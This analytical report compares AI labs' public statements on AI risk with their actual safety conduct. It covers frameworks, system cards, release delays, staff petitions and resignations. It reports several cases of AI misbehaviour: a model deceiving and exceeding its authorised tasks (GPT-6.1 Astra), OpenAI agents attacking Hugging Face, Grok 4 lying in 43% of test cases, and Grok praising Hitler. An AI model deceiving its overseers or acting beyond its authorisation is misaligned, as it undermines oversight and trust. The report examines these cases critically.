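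Signing the code gives outsiders little to inspect, because companies send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries, or nothing. The strictest part of the code covers only models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. That leaves out many of Mistral's smaller models. There is no public sign that Mistral has arranged outside safety tests before a launch or delayed a model because it was dangerous.

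Mistral now publishes a model card, a short document similar to a system card. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026) notes that the card makes deployers mainly responsible for safety controls. In August 2026 Mistral gave them a tool for this called Shieldstral. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it checks text and images against rules the deployer writes in ordinary language. Shieldstral should help a company that wants a safe product, but a criminal who downloads the model can leave it out.

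Mensch is still sceptical of restraint. In The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*, he answers a papal call to "disarm" AI by arguing that European companies can't give up defence work while their adversaries use the technology. Mistral also sells to armies, so we can infer little about his motives from this argument. His scepticism seems sincere and has lasted for years, but business interest predicts more of what his company does. It released open models when it needed attention and closed ones when it had something to sell, and it signed the code when the law made signing worthwhile.

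### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it to the public. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later told an interviewer that there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", and that he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. He objected to timid corporations, not to laws or people who fear human extinction, and he left a secure and very well-paid job over it.

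Millions of people, many of them teenagers, used their site to talk to invented characters. The company does not appear to have published a safety framework, a system card or any outside safety tests done before launch. The harm that followed did not involve frontier capabilities. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the characters. Other families brought similar cases.

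JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. JURIST also mentions that a 15-year-old who shot and killed two people at a Wisconsin school had used Character.AI, but this doesn't establish that the chatbot influenced her.

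Character.AI tightened its rules in steps, usually soon after legal or political trouble. It announced new protections on the day of Garcia's suit. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers. It announced the biggest change on October 29, 2025, one day after two American senators proposed a law against AI companions for children. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then.

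Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the ban to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. Fortune (2026) says the changes may also protect the company from further legal action, but Kentucky's attorney general still sued on January 8, 2026, as AI CERTs reports. The ban works only if the company can tell how old its users are. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that advocates for children praised the decision, but critics questioned whether the company can do this.

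Of the five companies, only Character.AI has clearly shown some restraint in release, the fourth measure. It estimated that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up only a little business.

Most of this happened after the founders had left. In August 2024 Google hired both of them back and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology. The ban came fourteen months later, and each step followed the lawsuits much more closely than the change of leadership. Business interest, under the threat of legal liability, is therefore the best explanation of the company's conduct, though the founders' departure might also have made it more careful. Conviction plausibly explains why Shazeer left Google in 2021 but explains his return less well, although Google had by then become willing to release chatbots.

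Accelerationists can point to Character.AI as an example of how society should correct mistakes, by letting companies try things and holding them liable for the results. The correction came about twenty months after the boy's death, and it depended on his family being able to sue and the company being able to withdraw the product. Withdrawal would have been impossible if people had downloaded the model and run it themselves.

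### How far open models are behind the frontier

The danger of releasing a model with few safeguards depends on what the model can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

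This lag goes up and down. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Open models are further behind in cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models.

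| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best in the world | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall | The best at each date in 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Laboratories often have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the figures show. With a cyber lag of about half a year, a closed developer that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders some months to repair their software before anyone can download an equivalent, and less if the gap keeps shrinking.

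None of the five companies makes the best open-weight model, so Mistral is more than three months behind the closed frontier overall. Character.AI said after its deal with Google that it would make more use of other developers' models, and its product doesn't need a frontier model. Nous is much further behind. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, but Nous took another thirteen months to turn it into Hermes 4. In Nous's own tests, Hermes 4 scored below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 in mathematics, science and coding. Raschka places the original R1, from January 2025, 130 days behind at launch. If Hermes 4 is about as good as that model, it was more than two years behind by December 2026. This scale doesn't apply to Extropic, and Mechanize works at the frontier through its customers.

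The open models with the most dangerous abilities come from companies with no known connection to e/acc. The Next Web reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, which supports Verdon's argument that open models help defenders. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that attackers can adapt within a week, but a hospital cannot.

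A developer evidently doesn't need an accelerationist founder to release a capable model with few working safeguards. Nous trained its models to refuse less because its founders believed in doing so, but Z.ai's model was far more capable and refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

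## Whether words match conduct at the largest AI labs

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Musk runs xAI, Altman runs OpenAI, Amodei runs Anthropic, and Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind. If leaders' beliefs about the danger determined how their companies behaved, all four would be careful, and about equally so.

### What the four leaders say

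Musk has been warning the longest. He wrote in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he has since put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10 to 20%. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI as a company, he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. He said in June 2025 that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model a month later, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it.

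The June remark is the argument from inevitability, and the July one resembles Verdon's calm about whatever comes after humans. Someone can evidently think the danger is large and still have accelerationist reasons to build quickly.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but Musk did not. Amodei called for pacing on September 12, 2026. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's endorsement, unlike Altman's, came with no promise to let in outside evaluators.

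The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the companies' conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The table shows the overall grades alongside the four measures of conduct.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's stated view | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI destroys humanity; backs pacing | Altman: AI could cause extinction; backs pacing | Amodei: AI could cause extinction; wants a legal speed limit | Hassabis: AI could cause extinction; backs pacing in principle |
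| Safety framework | Draft in February 2025, finished version in August | Since 2023, with a weaker pledge to pause by 2026 | Since 2023, with a weaker pledge to pause by 2026 | Since 2024, with a weaker pledge to pause by 2026 |
| System card at launch | Six weeks late for Grok 4 | Usually, but none for GPT-4.1 | Yes, for its main models | About three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Outside testing before release | Little public evidence | Yes, by a wide range of testers | Yes | Yes |
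| Delayed, limited or cancelled releases | None publicly known | Limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Limited Mythos; delayed training its next model | None publicly known |
| Overall grade, summer 2026 | F | C | C+ | C |

Leaders' beliefs seem to predict these grades fairly well. The three highest-scoring companies all have leaders who fear extinction, and Mistral, whose chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction, came last. However, the grades are not an independent test of whether words match conduct, because the experts also took account of what leaders say. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for dismissing them.

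xAI is a better test, because Musk's warnings should have raised its grade. It scored 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter that Musk signed, and he gave it $10 million in 2015, so hostility to him is an unlikely explanation.

### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and called it the most intelligent model in the world. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had no system card. At the Seoul summit the year before, xAI had promised to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed.

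Researchers at rival labs sharply criticized the omission. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had done its tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who noted that even the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes such documents. He also thought Grok's "companion mode", which offers users an artificial friend or partner, would amplify emotional dependence on chatbots.

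Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

Marks and Barak work for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI and Google also had lapses that spring. OpenAI published no model card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model. But anyone could check that Grok 4 had no card, whatever the critics' motives.

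xAI published one on August 20, six weeks after the launch. It showed Grok 4 scoring well above human experts on a test of solving practical problems in virology. That doesn't prove the model could help someone make a virus, but customers and governments would have wanted to know it in July. xAI then published short cards on the launch days of Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, so the criticism may have had some effect.

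### Incidents with Grok's output

Grok answers users on X, formerly Twitter, which xAI bought in March 2025. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

On July 8, the day before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who follows AI models closely, pointed to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. xAI later blamed other instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. Willison also relayed programmer Ian Bicking's remark that small changes to a prompt don't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, the prompt only exposed a weakness in how xAI had trained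 the model.

Grok 4 had a different fault. When asked for its opinion on a political subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. In a statement that Nolan quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what its maker thought. The company changed the prompt and published the new wording.

The most serious incident began in late December 2025, when X users used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. In January xAI restricted the feature to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of children who live there. The state alleges that staff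 warnings were ignored, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

None of these failures could have caused extinction. Musk also argues that training a model to be politically correct makes it dangerous by teaching it to lie, and that a truth-seeking AI would be safer. By that reasoning, loosening Grok's restrictions on speech was a safety measure, though others who consider AI equally dangerous might disagree that it reduces the danger.

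But the theory is no excuse for the sexual images or the missing card. The prompt incidents also matter to anyone who shares Musk's larger fear, because a company that can't predict what a sentence or two of instructions will do to a chatbot may find a far more capable system much harder to control.

### The dates of xAI's safety framework

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on February 10 of that year, just in time for the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The draft covered only models "not currently in development", which left out every version of Grok that people were using or that engineers were working on. xAI promised an update within three months but took more than six. The finished version, which xAI (2025) dated August 20, came out on the same day as Grok 4's card.

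One of xAI's thresholds shows how lenient a framework can be. The company would accept the risk of deception if a model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 passed after lying in 43% of cases.

xAI (2025) replaced this version on December 31, and stated in the new one that it complied with California's law on frontier AI. The law took effect the next day. xAI (2026) dated its current framework June 30, about a month before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The document borrows its categories of risk and much of its terminology from the European code of practice.

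| Version | Nearest outside deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 10, 2025 | Seoul pledge, due at a summit that opened on February 10 | None |
| August 20, 2025 | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, August 2, 2025 | 18 days late |
| December 31, 2025 | California's frontier AI law, January 1, 2026 | 1 day early |
| June 30, 2026 | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules, August 2, 2026 | 33 days early |

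Musk's beliefs had not changed since 2014, so they don't easily explain why the revisions matched California's deadline and the European terms. The dates alone can't prove a motive, though, and companies routinely revise such documents.

The current framework is an improvement on paper. xAI commits to assessing its models fully at least once a year and to releasing them publicly only after safety evaluations, and only if it judges the risks acceptable. This answers one of the Future of Life Institute's main criticisms, that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its release decisions. But xAI itself decides what is acceptable, and it mostly describes what it "may" do when a risk is too high, such as limiting a feature to trusted partners. It also calls exact scenarios for losing control of AI "speculative". That is defensible as a description of the details, but it is an odd emphasis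 for a company whose owner sees at least a one-in-ten chance of annihilation.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Before selling shares to the public in June, it had to disclose its risks to investors. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that these included the European, Californian and New York AI laws. Shareholders could lose money if xAI broke these laws, so the company had a new reason to do its paperwork carefully.

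xAI's other conduct did not obviously improve. It fell from fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index to seventh in summer 2026, and for the first time it did not return the institute's survey. The reviewers also found no results on whether its models could automate AI research, the ability behind fears of runaway self-improvement. Their evidence cutoff was four weeks before the new framework, so they could not give xAI credit for it.

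xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 9, 2026, and Grok 4.6 less than five weeks later, on August 12. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had no model card, but Park appears to be an AI persona on an automated news site, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, xAI may have broken California's law, which requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. According to *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026), the company presented Grok 4.6 as equal to two models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released within the previous ten weeks.

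Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on September 12, and SpaceX launched Grok 4.7, its most capable model yet, nine days later. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX also announced record scores on two tests of whether models block malicious biology and hacking requests.

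The company chose those tests itself, and a model could block every malicious request by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a better method, which also checks whether models answer harmless questions and whether their refusals withstand common tricks.

Nine days is too short to redesign a launch, so Grok 4.7 is weak evidence that Musk was insincere. He does not appear to have followed his three words with a commitment, which is stronger evidence. Supporting a slowdown also suited him both times, because a slowdown holds back the leading lab most. In 2023 he was starting a company that needed time to catch up with OpenAI, and in September 2026 xAI was still behind. Musk's warnings began long before he had an AI company to protect, so he probably believes them, but they have been a poor guide to what xAI does.

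### Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on September 12 to slow down voluntarily. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they waited for the government, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies took some action within three months.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters (2026) reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

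This is the clearest case of a laboratory giving up a frontier product for safety. OpenAI had already paid to train the model. The Future of Life Institute had complained that summer that the company's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers, but Jain's account suggests that OpenAI's tests can still stop a launch. Self-interest could explain part of the decision. Businesses don't want an agent that lies or strays from its task, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face while Congress was considering what to regulate. The sacrifice was also brief, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

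OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, by contrast, shows the government's caution. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

Anthropic has restrained itself more often. It restricted Mythos in April 2026, and in November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

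Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length, though he thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and can still produce better methods. The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic might learn about security or alignment in those weeks, which was the purpose of the delay.

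An action can be good evidence of sincerity and still achieve little. A company in a close race may lose a lot by starting six weeks late, even if its delay gives the world only a few extra days.

Both companies nevertheless kept releasing stronger models while calling for caution. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in under eleven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than two weeks before Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 by early December. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some cited competitors as a reason. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were saying they would support a pause if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, but neither offered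 to pause first.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration persuaded 16 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the companies had kept them.

They broke the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator it met, making 480 decisions in total. Two researchers scored each one separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

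| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

xAI has no score because it never made these promises. The order of the top three means little, since one point separates each from the next and the two researchers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about seven per company. The gap between these three and the average is more convincing.

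Some scores could also be too high. A company could earn a point for a good step even if something else it did undermined that step. Companies that made no image or audio generator received full marks for watermarking, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Other scores could be too low, because a company that protected its models well but didn't disclose how got no credit. That may partly explain the worst result, an average of 17% for keeping model weights secure.

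Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published newer scores, so the study can't show whether the companies kept their promises in 2025 or 2026. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group may have cared more about safety, or the administration may have started with the companies that already had the most staff and documents.

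### Creed, competition or law

Fear of extinction failed to predict conduct at xAI, where it should have predicted best because the company's leader has expressed it longest. It might still explain some of the difference between xAI and the other three labs. No known law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic to delay its training, and some of the people who made those decisions presumably feared what the models could do. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to large businesses that want dependable software, while Grok launched on a social network whose owner advertises its lack of restraint. These different customers would lead the companies to act differently even if all their leaders thought alike.

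The dates of xAI's documents follow legal deadlines much more closely than they follow Musk's warnings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from twelve developers, including all four laboratories. Many of these frameworks appeared before any law required one, so law can't explain why the practice began. Law seems to matter most for a company that would otherwise do less, and it has had little effect so far on how fast anyone builds.

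Competition best explains the overall pattern. It accounts for the quick succession of releases by companies whose leaders wanted to slow down, and for pledges to pause that now depend on what rivals do. Google's history also fits, since it declined to release Noam Shazeer's chatbot when it had no serious competitor, then launched a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. Competition doesn't force every decision, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each withstand a delay of some weeks, but neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place.

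## Hiring, safety staff and what employees believe

A founder's beliefs can also shape a company by affecting who joins and who stays. Guillaume Verdon thinks the AI laboratories used to select for people who feared AI. He told Hsu that when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area, in about early 2023, "every AI lab was a doomer lab". On Hsu's podcast, he also accused the laboratories' leaders of using a "cult" of clever, worried people to build a lucrative product.

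He is mostly right about what the leaders said in public. The heads of three laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as did xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta was an exception, because its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

Verdon's claim about motives is harder to check, since a leader would hire worried researchers whether he shared their fear or only exploited it. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, also attributes the warnings to a close-knit group. He writes that people from the rationalist community, the internet subculture that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, now staff the laboratories and the institutes that define AI safety. Duncan is a hostile critic, and his examples don't show what share of a laboratory's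 staff come from that community.

### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The directors ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to humanity rather than to investors. When Altman returned five days later, many people concluded that those who wanted faster AI development had defeated those who wanted more caution.

The staff played a large part in Altman's return. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97% of the company, too many for the letter to have been a vote for faster AI. Sutskever signed it, although he had helped to remove Altman and co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's other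 leader, Jan Leike, also called for the board to resign.

The directors explained Altman's dismissal as a matter of trust. Helen Toner, one of them, testified in 2026 that they had acted over concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly put in charge, had himself argued for slowing AI down, but he said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Trust still matters for safety, because directors can't supervise a dangerous technology if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

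Employees also had a lot of money at stake. According to Fortune (2023), they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A sale earlier that year had valued the company at about $29 billion, so shares worth $1 million then would sell for about $3 million if OpenAI survived. Fortune had also heard that a venture capital firm helped draft the letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that few of the employees wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic.

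Some employees who signed the letter were loyal to Altman, and others may have found it awkward to refuse when nearly all their colleagues had signed. Sutskever testified that he signed to stop the company from being destroyed. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what employees thought of AI's dangers. The crisis did help the accelerationists' cause, because Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

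### The employees' statement of July 2026

Laboratory staff expressed their views more directly on July 28, 2026, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

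The website soon listed 1,171 employees of frontier companies. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 two days after publication, and Willison later reported 1,324. The best breakdown by company comes from a copy of the list made on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Approximate share of the employer's staff |
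|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 21% at most |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 7% at most |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 0.1% |
| All others | 18 | 2% | Unknown |

The percentages in the last column are approximate. According to press reports, Anthropic had about 2,500 employees early in 2026 and OpenAI had about 4,500 in March. Both were growing quickly, so their true percentages in July were probably lower. Most people at Google and Meta do not work on frontier AI, so those companies' percentages are lower than they would be for their AI divisions alone.

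The differences between companies still fit what their leaders say. An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee. Mistral, whose chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction, had one anonymous signatory. xAI had at most three on the first day, since at least 15 of the 18 people in the bottom row worked elsewhere. Le360 names xAI among the signatories' employers, so at least one employee there had signed by July 30. xAI's low number might reflect its staff's beliefs or their caution about contradicting Elon Musk, who had not yet endorsed pacing.

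Many of the signatories are very senior, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Further down the list, seniority is harder to judge from titles, because OpenAI and Anthropic call both junior and senior people "Member of Technical Staff". Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, is listed under that title. Recruiters and salespeople also signed.

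Signing took little courage at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatories. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that both companies officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request also places no burden on the signatories' employers unless a government acts on it, and any resulting limits should apply to their rivals too.

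The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree. In the published comments, Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than a panicked one. Luke Drago of the start-up Thinking Machines shares Verdon's fear that many plans for a pause would concentrate power, but concludes that people should start designing a better plan now.

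The statement is good evidence that more than a thousand people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but it can't show what most of their colleagues think. Someone who didn't sign might favour acceleration, distrust the government, dislike petitions or never have seen this one.

### What surveys of researchers show

A survey can reach people who would never sign a petition. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey on this question in late 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%.

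Respondents chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose much slower than the current speed, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster, a gap too small to mean much given that 85% of those invited didn't answer.

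The median respondent among these researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and about 70% wanted more emphasis on safety research. Many people who wanted faster AI evidently also wanted more work on safety, which is closer to Vitalik Buterin's position than to Verdon's.

The answers are three years old, and AI has sped up since. A researcher who was content with the pace of 2023 and still prefers it might now ask for a slowdown. Most respondents also worked outside the frontier laboratories. No laboratory appears to have published a survey asking a representative sample of its own staff whether AI should go faster or slower.

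Insiders' impressions give some evidence of what employees believe. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks says more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both work on safety at the company best known for it, so they may be generalising from unusually worried colleagues.

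### Safety teams at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI announced Sutskever and Leike's team, Superalignment, in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which suggests he objected more to how OpenAI built frontier models than to building them at all.

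In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told *Fortune* that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people in February 2026.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. The July list includes OpenAI employees in alignment, preparedness and safety research, and a recruiter who specialises in safety researchers. Kokotajlo also didn't count people who worked on ordinary misuse. OpenAI may well have had more safety staff in 2026 than in 2023, but the repeated closures show how easily management could break a promise to a team that couldn't enforce it.

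xAI had far fewer to lose. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. According to CNN, three staff members with responsibility for safety or model behaviour left shortly before users began making sexual images of real people with Grok. They did not publicly blame the company's attitude to safety. But such a small team could hardly have tested every new feature properly, whatever its members believed.

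Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who signed the 2023 statement, left in August 2025 and set up an investment firm to support AI safety research, among other things. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Most gave reasons other than safety, or gave none, so their departures are weak evidence of a dispute about safety.

### Coxon and others who left

On September 8, 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had spent three years at the two companies, working on pretraining rather than safety. Coxon was therefore warning about his own speciality, whereas a colleague on a safety team might expect to gain influence or funding if more people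 worried about AI.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still stood to gain from the race he condemned. Even so, giving up Anthropic shares just before a planned stock-market listing is much better evidence of conviction than signing the July statement, which he had also done.

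Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He complained that competition would eventually force companies to skip steps, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify carrying on. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, but it does show that at least one well-placed researcher probably believed the warnings. Critics, including Musk, nevertheless attacked his motives.

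Others have left laboratories for less clear reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in early 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore wrote in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter gave almost no specifics. Alex Turner published his reasons for leaving Google DeepMind in July. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), his account begins with the government's pressure on Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models, a different concern from extinction.

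Resignations like these can make a laboratory less cautious even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about AI, and each year 20% of them leave, compared with 10% of the others. If the company hired no one, the worried share would fall from 40% to 32% in three years. Coxon recognises this in his appeal to other researchers. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they can do more effectively while they still work there.

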